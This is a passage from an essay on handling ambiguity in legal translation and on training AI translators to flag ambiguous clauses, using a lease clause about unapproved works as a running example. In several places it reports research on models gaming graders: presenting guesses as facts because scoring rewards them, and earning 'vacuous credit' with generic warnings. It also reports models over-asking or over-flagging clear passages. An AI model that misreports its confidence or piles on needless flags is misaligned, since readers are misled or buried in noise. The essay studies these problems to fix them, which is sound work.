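Software can do much of the comparing. Oksanen trained the same small model to compare the English manual with its translation and flag any difference. It found 91% of the planted errors overall and 96% of the weakened obligations. But on real Finnish text, most of the alerts that Oksanen checked were false, often because the same meaning is worded differently in Finnish. The model was also trained to find errors, so detecting lost readings would require training examples in which the translation is correct under one reading of the source but excludes another.

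### Keeping the ambiguities that matter

These methods can find far more doubtful passages than a reader needs to know about. An ambiguity is material if its readings give someone different rights, duties or sums to pay. A translator can test for this in three steps.

1. Write out each reading as a sentence with only that meaning.
2. Apply both sentences to the same plausible set of facts.
3. Keep the passage if the outcomes differ. If they agree, try other plausible facts before dropping it.

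The unapproved boiler is enough for the tenant clause to pass. A duty to clean "the kitchen and bathroom on the second floor" is also ambiguous, because "on the second floor" may describe both rooms or only the bathroom. But if the flat has one kitchen and one bathroom, both on that floor, the tenant has to clean the same rooms either way, and the translator can ignore the ambiguity.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) also uses concrete cases to measure ambiguity. A group of people, or a model playing different people, judges whether a rule permits or prohibits each case. The score for a case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the average judgement that the rule permits it. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. If 24 of 30 readers thought the tenant could refuse to pay for the unapproved boiler, and the other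 six disagreed, the score would be 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64.

Scores from simulated readers had a correlation of 0.48 with scores from real people on 20 university speech policies. Asking a model directly to rate each policy's ambiguity did much worse. But the score does not separate ambiguity from vagueness, since readers could also disagree about whether six weeks is a "reasonable time". That is a good reason to write out the possible readings before applying them to facts.

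Translators can also use Dong and colleagues' method of generating cases, which is to give a model two policies and ask for a case that complies with one and violates the other. A translator could instead give the model two readings of a clause and ask for realistic events in which somebody would owe money under only one of them. If the model finds none after a serious attempt, the ambiguity is probably immaterial.

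### Ambiguities that only a dispute reveals

This test can miss ambiguities because the translator has to supply the facts in advance, and some ambiguities appear only after later events. "The landlord" looks clear until the building has a new owner. A translator who tests the lease only against the facts on the day of signing would wrongly dismiss this ambiguity. Nahum and colleagues call a related problem "latent ambiguity", where two meanings give the same answer now but may lead to different ones later.

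Many of the events that expose an ambiguity are foreseeable, such as the sale of a building, the death of a tenant, a company's insolvency or the early end of a contract. A model can check each clause against a standard list of these events to see whether any of them makes a name, date or duty unclear. For any lease, the sale of the building would be near the top of the list. For "judicial authority", the model could list the bodies that might issue a warrant in each country. The question of whether the term covers prosecutors and police boards would then come up before anyone was arrested.

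Some evidence also suggests that the wording of a text can predict disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal on contracts in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A model's clarity scores for the contracts predicted which ones people later disputed, with an AUROC of about 0.75. The scoring criteria were written for those contracts, so a lease would need its own criteria.

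Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss ambiguities that arise only in situations no policy writer would have anticipated. A translator can report which kinds of events it tested, but it should not tell the tenant that every unflagged clause has only one meaning.

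## When to keep, flag, ask about or resolve an ambiguity, and how to write the flag

A translator who has found a possible second reading can decide what to do in four steps.

1. If the context settles the meaning, translate that meaning.
2. If the target language can hold the same readings, carry them across.
3. If it cannot, send a query to someone who can answer it.
4. If nobody can answer in time, choose a reading provisionally and flag the passage.

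Silence is right at the first step, because the context has resolved the ambiguity and there is nothing left to report. But a model may too readily treat an ambiguity as resolved. A good test is whether it can cite the words that resolve it, such as a definition of "Works" elsewhere in the lease. A general claim about what leases usually mean is not enough. Silence is also acceptable at the fourth step if the ambiguity is immaterial.

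Preserving the ambiguity in the translation comes before asking the client about it, because it requires almost nothing from the client and leaves the decision to the people entitled to make it. However, it doesn't alert readers to the ambiguity. A tenant who reads "les travaux et les inspections ayant reçu l'approbation du bailleur" may notice only one reading, just as a tenant reading the English might. That is good enough for a text that binds both parties, but a tenant who wants to know what he will have to pay also needs a flag.

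### Carrying both readings through the translation

*Ambiguity Preserving Machine Translation using Packed Representations* (Emele and Dorna, 1998) describes software designed to preserve ambiguities in translation. One example is the German sentence "wir treffen die Kollegen in Berlin" (we meet the colleagues in Berlin), which can mean either that the meeting takes place in Berlin or that the colleagues live there. The English sentence has the same two readings.

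One way to preserve both readings would be to translate each separately, list every English sentence that could express it, and look for a sentence on both lists. Emele and Dorna rejected this because the number of readings can grow exponentially with sentence length. Ten independent ambiguities with two readings each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. They instead kept a single grammatical analysis and marked each ambiguity where it arose.

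1. The software turns the German sentence into a list of numbered items. The meeting is item 1 and the colleagues are item 3.
2. It cannot tell which of them "in Berlin" describes, so it records that the phrase belongs to X, where X = 1 or X = 3.
3. Translation rules replace the German words with English ones. None of these rules depends on X, so the "or" stays in place.
4. The software looks for an English sentence that fits both values of X, and produces "We will meet the colleagues in Berlin". It passes over "In Berlin we will meet the colleagues", which fits only one.

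Japanese requires a choice, because "Berlin" takes the particle "de" if the meeting is there and "no" if the colleagues are from there. The software then splits the analysis only at that word, into "X = 1 with *de*, or X = 3 with *no*". If no other component can resolve the ambiguity, a human translator chooses.

For the tenant clause, the same method would record the alternatives for what "approved" describes with a single "or", and split only at the French participle, into "approuvés" and "approuvées". It would probably miss "ayant reçu l'approbation du bailleur", because it builds sentences from direct counterparts of the source words. A current language model can easily suggest that rewording, but nothing in how it translates makes it search for one.

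A language model has no explicit "or" that a program could inspect. It converts the English into long lists of numbers and generates the French piece by piece, each based on what came before. The numbers may reflect both readings, but no separate component checks whether the finished sentence still allows both. Developers can approximate this check by having the model test its French draft against a list of the readings.

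Few developers would want to return to the old design, which relied on explicit grammars and translation rules. Emele and Dorna were still building their system, which was meant for instruction manuals.

### Asking someone who can answer

ISO 20771, *Legal translation*, a voluntary 2020 standard for individual translators, requires the translator to ask the client what the translated document is for and who will read it, and to raise potential issues as queries while preparing the file. *Is the Jury Still Out on ISO 20771?* (Curtis, 2021) reports that Germany's national standards body rejected the standard, although 88% of the participating members voted in favour. The standard excludes machine translation, even when a person edits the output, but an AI developer can still copy its sequence by having the system ask about the document's purpose, then about doubtful passages, before it translates.

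EU translators can often reach the drafters before a law is final, so one query can improve every language version. The institutions also employ lawyer-linguists, whom ISO describes as legally trained people who advise on the wording of legislation and may compare its language versions. The EU's Translation Centre tries to prevent some queries by giving authors a booklet on how to write for translation. Even the right people may be unable to answer a query about a negotiated UN text. The sponsors of Resolution 242 could hardly have told a translator whether "territories" meant all the territories without reopening the negotiations.

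Usually only one party to a contract has hired the translator. If the landlord's solicitor replies that the tenant pays for all works, that is only the landlord's position. The translator should ask both parties to confirm the answer, or at least tell the tenant that the French translation follows the landlord's answer.

Translators can also ask a colleague about text that seems ambiguous. The American Translators Association (2020) accepts this in a commentary on its code of ethics, as long as the translator disguises confidential details. A colleague or a second AI model may spot a definition that the translator missed, but neither has more power than the translator to decide what the tenant owes.

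A query is easier for a client to answer if it describes an event. "If a contractor replaces the boiler without your approval, does the tenant pay?" is better than a question about the scope of a modifier.

Some translation software already prompts users to resolve ambiguities themselves. The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025) reports that the German company DeepL announced such a feature, called Clarify, in March 2025. According to DeepL's *How we made Clarify*, Clarify's questions cover matters such as gender, formality, abbreviations, date formats and words with several meanings. The software generates the questions separately from the translation and groups them so that users do not have to specify the same lawyer's gender repeatedly. Early prototypes took 20 seconds to produce questions, and the finished product takes about two.

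DeepL's list of question types does not include modifiers such as "approved by the landlord", so the feature might miss the ambiguity in the tenant clause. A DeepL engineer says that, having seen the questions, "I can be confident that there are no ambiguities". Many users will probably draw the same conclusion, which is a mistake because the software may have missed one.

A translator also has to know when to stop asking. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which tests models in multi-turn conversations, found that most models ask too little as the conversation goes on, but tend to keep asking when users refuse to give more information. A sensible rule is to ask once, set a deadline, and then flag the ambiguity if it remains unresolved. Su and Cardie would also accept a model that refuses to answer until the user clarifies an ambiguous question. For a forty-page lease, that would mean withholding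 the whole translation because of one unclear clause.

### What silence costs

A flag takes up a reader's time, and silence risks a costly mistake. A simple rule compares the two. Suppose €40,000 of unapproved works is at stake, the translator silently gives the likelier reading, and that reading has a probability *p* of being right. If it is wrong, someone who relied on it loses €40,000. The average cost of silence is therefore

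(1 − *p*) × €40,000.

At *p* = 0.95, the expected cost of resolving the ambiguity silently is €2,000. If a lawyer needs perhaps €50 worth of time to read a flag, flagging is forty times cheaper. The two costs are equal when (1 − *p*) × €40,000 = €50, which gives *p* = 0.99875. Resolving silently is cheaper only above that level, where the translator is wrong less than once in 800 such clauses.

Under this rule, translators should flag ambiguities less often when little money is at stake. With €500 at stake, the break-even point is *p* = 0.90, so a translator who is 95% sure should not raise the ambiguity with the lawyer. Most documents contain far more ambiguities with small amounts at stake than with €40,000 at stake, which is a good reason not to flag everything.

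The calculation also assumes that the unapproved works will certainly happen and that a flag would prevent the whole loss. If the chance of such works is only 10%, and a flag would save only half the money because the landlord will not concede the whole point, the amount at stake falls to €40,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = €2,000 and the break-even point to 0.975. At *p* = 0.95 the flag is still worth sending, but its expected saving is only €100, against a cost of €50.

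The probability *p* is the weakest part of the rule. If the parties deliberately left the point open, neither reading is what they both meant, and *p* can at most predict what a court would decide. A model's estimate may also be wrong, and a developer would need to see about 2,400 similar clauses without an error to be 95% confident that the model errs less than once in 800. For an authentic text, even a reliable *p* does not justify resolving the ambiguity silently, because the translator has no authority to settle the parties' rights.

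### Writing the flag

Suppose the landlord's standard French form requires a short participle, so the translator cannot use "ayant reçu l'approbation". The translator writes "approuvés" and sends the tenant this flag, in French:

> In clause 7.2, the English phrase "works and inspections approved by the landlord" has two readings. Either (a) you pay only for works and inspections the landlord has approved, or (b) you pay for all works, approved or not, and for approved inspections. If a contractor replaces the boiler without the landlord's approval, you pay under (b) but not under (a). The French follows (a) because clause 9 requires the landlord's approval for other large expenses, but clause 9 does not settle the point. I suggest asking the landlord to confirm in writing which reading is meant before you sign.

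The clause number and the English words let a lawyer check the problem in the original. The readings are complete sentences, so the tenant can compare them without knowing any grammar, and the boiler example shows him why the difference matters. Giving the reason for the choice lets someone else disagree with it. If the French had kept both readings, the translator would write that in the flag instead of naming a chosen reading.

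Here is a bad flag for the same lease:

> Some terms in this document may be ambiguous or may have no exact equivalent in French. Please consult a qualified professional.

A flag that is true of almost any lease gives the tenant nothing to ask about. A more specific flag can also be useless. "In clause 7.2, 'approuvés' could also be 'approuvées'" identifies the right word, but few tenants would realise that the extra letter could cost them €40,000. A flag can also mislead, for example by calling reading (a) "correct" and mentioning reading (b) only as a technicality.

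### Where to put the flag

The flag should stay outside the binding text. If a note is in clause 7.2 when the parties sign, one of them may later argue that the note is part of the contract.

- A footnote stays close to the clause and survives printing. It suits a convenience translation, but in a signed contract it may look like one of the terms.
- A margin comment works well in a draft, where lawyers can reply to it. It may disappear when somebody accepts the changes or exports the file.
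- A separate report has room for a full explanation and can list the most serious problems first. The danger is that somebody forwards the translation without it.
- Parallel versions show a French wording for each reading side by side. They make the difference very clear to a lawyer, but three ambiguous clauses would require eight complete versions of the lease (2³), so they are practical only for single clauses.

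Translators of recorded speech also use columns. The American Translators Association describes a four-column format that makes transcripts and their translations easier to compare with rival versions if someone challenges them.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Handout for Contract Court Interpreters* favours short notes. A translator who finds a word or phrase unclear translates it literally and adds "[sic]". For illegible words, the translator adds a note in brackets or at the bottom of the page. "[sic]" would not work well for the tenant clause because it marks the wording as odd without explaining either reading, and readers usually take it to mark a mistake. The literal French translation would also convey only one of the readings, even with "[sic]" after it.

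### How the order changes with the use

For an authentic text, a provisional choice with a flag is a poor last resort, because the flag will not appear in the official journal or the signed contract. The translator should preserve the ambiguity, even if the wording is clumsier. If that is impossible, publication or signing should wait until someone with authority decides the meaning or changes the original.

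Translators of evidence have less freedom. Cross (2015), in *Best Practices in Translations for Legal Evidence*, compares them to court interpreters, who add, omit and correct nothing. He advises against correcting even an obvious error, because the correction could turn a document that supports the client's case into one that contradicts it. The translator can point out problems in footnotes, but the client may ask to have the footnotes removed before certification, so a flag may reach the client's lawyer but not the judge.

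In a 2018 article for the American Translators Association, Cross says that translators who do not like what a translation certificate says should have it reworded or refuse to sign it. A translator could therefore insist on naming the ambiguous clause in the certificate. The translator can also legitimately ask the client for documents that may settle the meaning, but not which reading would help the case.

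With a convenience translation, a clean sentence and a separate flag will often serve the reader better than wording that preserves the ambiguity. A blog post by a legal translator, Our Languages' *Machine translation and AI in legal translation* (2026), describes lawyers using machine translation to get a preliminary understanding of many documents before a trial. These lawyers need a short list of the passages that could change the case. The post also warns that output that merely sounds legal can create false confidence, so flagging nothing is risky even here. Cross notes that clients who "just want to know what it says" often later file the same translation in court, usually without consulting the translator. An AI translator should therefore keep its list of ambiguities with the file, even if the first reader does not want to see it.

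In live interpreting, there is no time for a written note. CEPEJ, a Council of Europe body that works on court efficiency, advises judges and lawyers in its *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026) to deal with ambiguity openly on the record rather than expect interpreters "to silently resolve" unclear content. The California Courts have interpreters render exactly what a speaker said and let the judge or attorneys request clarification.

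That works if the ambiguity survives in the other language. If the target language forces a choice between meanings, the judge hears a clear sentence and has no reason to ask. Rules from Fairfax County, Virginia, require interpreters to ask the court's permission before explaining a problem that only they can clear up. An AI interpreter would need an equivalent, such as a signal on the judge's screen, so that the judge can decide whether to stop the witness.

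Some translations have no human reader. A property company's software might translate the lease, extract the payment terms and pay the invoices, and a footnote would not stop a wrong payment. The translation system should pass on both readings as data, much as Emele and Dorna's software kept its "or". The payment program can then pay whatever is due under both readings and hold the €40,000 until a person has looked at the clause. If the company has assigned nobody to do this, it should not automate the payment.

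### Too many flags

The best evidence on how people respond to frequent warnings comes from medicine, where software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them of recommended care. Clinicians who receive too many warnings may start to ignore them, which researchers call alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians received at New York-area clinics (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

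An effect of that size would change the cost rule considerably. Suppose the flag on the tenant clause saves €2,000 on average, and the translator adds a trivial flag elsewhere. If the trivial flag makes the reader 30% less likely to act on the tenant flag, it costs €600 in lost savings as well as €50 in reading time.

The medical figures may not apply to leases. A clinician who dismisses a reminder may have read it and had a good reason, and a lawyer reviewing a contract has more time than a doctor with a patient waiting. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians using existing records, not an experiment, so the number of reminders may not have caused the difference. They cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. The clinicians they studied did not become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time,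 so the problem may be too many uninformative warnings at once more than gradual boredom.

Repetition is the easiest problem to fix. If "approved by the landlord" follows a list in nine clauses, one flag can cover all nine. The medical review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* discusses tiered alerts, which separate urgent warnings from minor ones and have worked at individual sites. A translator could similarly put the few ambiguities with the largest expected losses on the first page and list the others at the end. Pop-up windows are probably a bad choice, since *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* describes them as the least preferred way to get clinicians to accept alerts.

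### Flags that protect the translator

A flag can also protect the person or company that writes it. Once the tenant has received a warning, the translator can blame him for relying on the wrong reading. This gives AI developers a reason to flag too much. Extra flags take them almost no effort to add but take up readers' time, and even a warning on page 30 that nobody noticed may help the developer in a dispute. Such a warning may leave the tenant worse off, because he can no longer easily argue that the French text misled him.

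Human translators think about self-protection too. Cross advises them to certify a translation only "to the best of my knowledge and belief". He also warns that an email about a suspected mistake in an existing translation creates a written record, and that clients may prefer a telephone call. He had never heard of anyone suing a translator over a translation used as evidence, but a company whose model translates leases for millions of people might face a greater risk of being sued, and so have a stronger reason to protect itself.

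This objection is convincing against general disclaimers but much weaker against specific flags. The flag on clause 7.2 gives the tenant a question to ask the landlord. It also exposes the translator to criticism, because anyone can check whether both readings are real and whether the reason for choosing one is sound. Clients can discourage defensive flagging by treating trivial flags as defects and rejecting general disclaimers as an excuse for missed ambiguities. They should also require flags before the parties sign, while the tenant can still ask the landlord to rewrite the clause.

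## How to train a model to flag ambiguity

Most translation training pairs each source passage with one reference translation, so a model learns from many finished texts and few, if any, flags. Common scoring methods also discourage flags. *PEGRL* (2026), which describes a method for training translation models, reports its results partly in chrF++, a measure of how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with the reference. If the reference for the tenant clause has "approuvés", writing "approuvées" barely lowers the score because only one letter differs, while writing "approuvés" and adding a three-sentence note lowers it far more.

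Human graders can also penalise the note. Many of them use MQM, a standard scheme for marking translation errors. The version in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) has a category for additions, meaning text that matches nothing in the source, and a note fits that description. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) prompts an AI grader to penalise added information.

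The same principle could count against resolving the ambiguity silently. The MQM version also has a category for "unwarranted specificity", and "approuvés" specifies that the works need approval, which the English leaves open. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that resolving an ambiguity without evidence from the context adds information that the source lacks. But a grader can easily see a note, and has to notice that the English has a second reading before marking down "approuvés".

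Developers also train models on people's ratings, usually through a reward model that predicts what raters will like. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. A rater who has missed the ambiguity in a lease may find a note about it puzzling and prefer the French translation without one.

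### The argument that grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) explains more generally why models present guesses as facts. The explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. Models may make similar errors with rare legal terms.

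Later training could teach the model to admit doubt, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. Suppose a test asks whether the tenant pays for the unapproved boiler, and the answer key is "no". A model that gives "no" a 60% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.6 points for answering "no" and zero for replying that the clause has two readings. Under right-or-wrong grading, any answer that might be correct has a higher expected score than an admission of doubt. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, with no credit for "I don't know".

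"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a mistake. If the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, a right answer should score 1 point, "I don't know" should score 0, and a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the guess about the boiler, which has a 60% chance of being right, has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

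In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 4,326 factual questions. They added a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two conflict. This reduced errors but also cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

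This argument applies only partly to ambiguity. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its definition of error does not cover cases where a user asks about "phones" but means land lines. A translator can also answer and admit doubt at once, by writing "approuvés" and adding a flag. It loses points only if the grader penalises the flag. Developers can avoid this penalty by having the model put flags in a separate field and scoring that field separately from the translation.

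Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that OpenAI's proposed remedy would harm the user experience. In a version published by Stuff, he adds that checking confidence takes more computation than guessing, and that commercial incentives favour fast, confident answers. Computing cost matters less for a lease, where a lawyer's time is expensive and a mistake could cost €40,000.

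Some evidence from translation supports his point about users. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) reports that people rarely used the system's tools for resolving ambiguities and overwhelmingly preferred automatic translation, even when it was imperfect. But those tools had users mark the structure of sentences, which is much more work than reading a flag.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists grading as one explanation for false answers, along with raters' preference for agreeable answers and a mathematical argument that every language model will give false answers to some inputs. If that argument is right, better grading can reduce confident mistakes but not eliminate them.

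### Training passages that differ only in context

If every training example contains a flag, the model may learn to flag everything. A better method is to train on groups of nearly identical passages, some ambiguous and others with context that settles the meaning. Each passage below begins with the tenant clause, and the instructions say that the tenant wants to know what he will have to pay.

| Sentence added elsewhere in the lease | Correct response |
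|---|---|
| None | Translate and flag both readings |
| "The tenant owes nothing for works that the landlord has not approved." | "approuvés", no flag |
| "The tenant shall pay for works even if the landlord has not approved them." | "approuvées", no flag |
| "The landlord shall announce inspections in writing." | Translate and flag both readings |

Without the last passage, the model could learn the shortcut that a passage with an extra sentence is always clear. To prevent other shortcuts, developers should also vary the nouns, the wording and the distance between the clause and the sentence that settles its meaning.

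Question-answering researchers already have such data. The AmbigQA dataset, which Su and Cardie used, contains both ambiguous and clear questions. It pairs each ambiguous question with rewrites that each specify one meaning.

The closest example in translation concerns gender. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) trained models to offer masculine and feminine forms only when the English leaves a person's gender open. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish versions because either person may be a man or a woman, while "She is a boss" has only one. The researchers combined a test set of sentences for which a model should offer alternatives with a set for which it should not.

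They published about 50,000 training sentence pairs for each of five language pairs, including English to French, but considered this set too small and narrow to train a good model, so they generated more data from ordinary translations. Software found the people whose gender was ambiguous, made an all-masculine and an all-feminine version of each translation, and merged the two, keeping both forms wherever they differed. A similar process could produce "approuvés/approuvées" for the tenant clause, but detecting what a modifier describes is harder than detecting an ungendered noun.

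### Finding and labelling legal examples

Litigated clauses are an obvious source of training examples, because two parties have already argued for different readings. But they are an unusual sample. Each side had a lawyer looking for a reading that helped its case, and a court may call a text clear even when some of its judges disagree. A model may also recognise a famous case, like the one over the meaning of "chicken", so developers should change the names, goods and facts.

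Official language versions that differ, like those of the data protection directive, are another source of training examples once someone has removed the plain translation errors. Translators' queries record careful readers' doubts from before any dispute arose, but many are confidential, and some concern unfamiliar terms rather than ambiguity.

AI models can help propose ambiguous examples. For *VIDA* (2026), a translation dataset of image captions whose ambiguity depends on the picture, two models suggested ambiguities and a further step merged their lists. Lawyers would then have to check any suggestions for legal clauses.

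*Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that disagreement between annotators can be a sign of the ambiguity they are looking for. If four lawyers read the tenant clause one way and a fifth reads it the other way, a majority vote removes the evidence that it has two readings. But annotators also disagree for other reasons. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement among people who graded translations, and on some tasks AI graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

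Annotators should write out the readings they see, then judge the readings that others wrote. Suppose one of five lawyers reads a clause differently from the other four. If all five accept that reading as possible once they see it, the clause is ambiguous. If only two accept it, the developer can record that 40% did instead of forcing a yes or no.

The labels also have to distinguish a defensible choice from an error. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), on translations from Pali, gives AI judges three reference translations and a separate label for "valid variation". Under a label like that, both "approuvés" and "approuvées" would rightly pass, but the label wouldn't penalize a model for failing to flag the ambiguity, so flagging needs its own label.

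### Instructions and examples

The easiest method is to tell the model to say when it is uncertain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on factual questions. When GPT-5 mini was told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 29%. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%, but it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

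More precise instructions worked better. Zong and colleagues asked for a confidence estimate, added principles about honesty, and stated that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and withheld only about a fifth of its correct answers, although 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. Stating the score for abstaining had the most effect. A translator's instructions should likewise state the penalty for a false flag, because "flag anything unclear" leaves the threshold for flagging undefined, as do the broad principles in documents such as Anthropic's constitution.

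Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, compared instructions with several kinds of training. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 1,952 questions about financial tables. Some of the questions left out a detail, such as the year. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer.

| Method | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score |
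|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Instruction to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Instruction to ask or answer | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

When the instructions let the model choose whether to ask for clarification, it did so more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. Its answers improved, but it never asked a clarifying question.

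Fine-tuning has worked better in translation, on the narrower problem of gender. Garg and colleagues report that models trained on their enlarged dataset outperformed those trained only on the original examples, and could handle language pairs outside the training data. The small mBART-50 translator also learned from examples to use neutral pronouns. These models only had to learn a fixed format or a few pronouns, whereas a model that flags an ambiguity in a lease has to explain two readings.

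### Preferences and rewards

In preference training, a developer shows the model two responses and trains it to make the better one more likely. The better response flags the ambiguity when the tenant clause appears alone, but not when another sentence settles the meaning.

Raters may still favour a translation without flags if they judge it immediately. According to Li and colleagues, Zhang, Knox and Choi address this problem in chatbots by simulating the next turns of the conversation before choosing between responses. A clarifying question then gets credit for the better answer that follows. Before raters judge the translation of a lease, the developer could show them what happens when the landlord sends the bill for the boiler.

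Reinforcement learning scores a model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers already use it for translation. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a translator trained with an AI grader that scores qualities such as accuracy, fluency and cultural appropriateness. Nothing in these general criteria indicates that the tenant clause has two readings.

Passage-specific rules can help train a model to flag ambiguity. The *Last Translation Benchmark* attaches a verification rule to each difficult passage, a written condition that a correct translation must meet. One of its rules limits an error message to fewer than 20 characters. A rule for the tenant clause could require a flag that states both readings. The prompt should not reveal the rule during training, since models do far better on that benchmark when told what to look for.

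*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for combining several rules, *r* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ, where *s*ₖ is the score on rule *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. If stating both readings has a weight of 3 and quoting the English words has a weight of 1, a flag that only quotes the English earns 1 point out of 4.

*Autorubric* (2026) tested such rewards on general instruction-following. It trained a small Qwen model on about 320 prompts, each with around seven rules. Perfect responses to 81 validation prompts rose from 21 to 30. Average training scores rose for three passes through the data and then declined.

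Li and colleagues gave their model 0.3 points for asking for clarification when a question was ambiguous and no points for correctly not asking. They deducted 0.3 points when it failed to ask about an ambiguous question or asked about a clear one. They also rewarded clarifying questions whose answers helped. Without the reward for when to ask, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) also rewards models for when and what they ask, and reports more successful conversations that took less time.

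Training can reward abstention in the same way. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

These experiments on asking and abstaining come from question answering and task dialogue, not translation. Li and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, in English only, with a simulated user who knew what the question meant and always cooperated. A landlord asked about the clause may not know what it means, or may give the answer that suits him.

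### Setting the cost of a false flag

Suppose a correct flag earns 1 point, a missed ambiguity costs 1, a false flag costs *x* and correct silence earns 0. If the probability that the passage is ambiguous is *p*, the expected scores are:

- flag: *p* − (1 − *p*)*x*
- silence: −*p*

Flagging is better when *p* − (1 − *p*)*x* > −*p*. This simplifies to *p*(2 + *x*) > *x*, so the model should flag when

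*p* > *x*/(2 + *x*).

With *x* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2.5 = 20%, and with *x* = 2, it is 2/4 = 50%. Li and colleagues' reward for when to ask corresponds to *x* = 1, since multiplying every score by 0.3 doesn't change the threshold. Its threshold would be 33% if the model earned no other rewards.

The same formula works when annotators disagree. If 40% of them accept the second reading, the developer can use *p* = 0.4, and the best response is to flag at *x* = 0.5 but not at *x* = 2.

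To choose *x*, a developer can start from the cost of mistakes. If a flag takes €50 to read and saves €2,000 when the ambiguity is real, flagging is worthwhile when the probability of a real ambiguity is above 50/2,000 = 2.5%, which corresponds to an *x* of about 0.05. If an extra flag also distracts the reader from another one and so loses €600 in savings, the threshold rises to 650/2,000 = 32.5%, and *x* to about 0.96. The right *x* depends heavily on the stakes and on the number of other flags, so one value will not suit every clause. Developers should also label immaterial ambiguities as passages where silence is correct, or training will reward trivial flags.

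The mix of training passages matters too. Two of the four passages in the contrasting group need a flag. At *x* = 0.5, a model that flags all four averages 0.25 points and one that flags none averages −0.5, so a model can improve a great deal by flagging everything, without learning which passages need a flag. At *x* = 2, both strategies average −0.5, while flagging only the right two averages 0.5.

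A model trained only on such groups may still act as if half of all clauses were ambiguous, so developers should also train it on ordinary leases in which nearly every clause is clear. A good threshold cannot make up for poor estimates of *p*. The negative scores in Kalai and colleagues' test suggest that even strong models can be overconfident when mistakes are heavily penalized.

### How training goes wrong

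A model can earn points for a general warning if the grader accepts any note that mentions ambiguity. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls points "vacuous credit" when a response keeps them even after the evidence the rule requires is removed. Developers can run the same check on a flag by deleting the two readings from it and grading it again, and if the score stays the same, the rule is too loose.

Developers can also reward a flag for what it helps a reader do. Li and colleagues rewarded each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability a fixed model assigned to the correct answer. In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward without giving the year. A model working from instructions alone replied "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information and gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.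 Without this reward, the answer score after a question fell from 0.768 to 0.700, and in a smaller model it fell almost to zero. To score a flag in a similar way, developers could give a second model only the French lease and the note, then check whether it can say who pays for the boiler under each reading.

Rewarding flags can also teach a model to invent ambiguities. The penalty *x* and the clear passages in each group discourage this, and the grader can check each reading against the whole lease. The evidence suggests that such penalties help but are not enough. Li and colleagues' model still asked for clarification on 26% of the clear questions in its main test. On two sets of general-knowledge questions from outside its training, the rates were 5.6% and 9.4%. Even at 5.6%, a translator would add about 22 false flags to a lease with 400 clear clauses.

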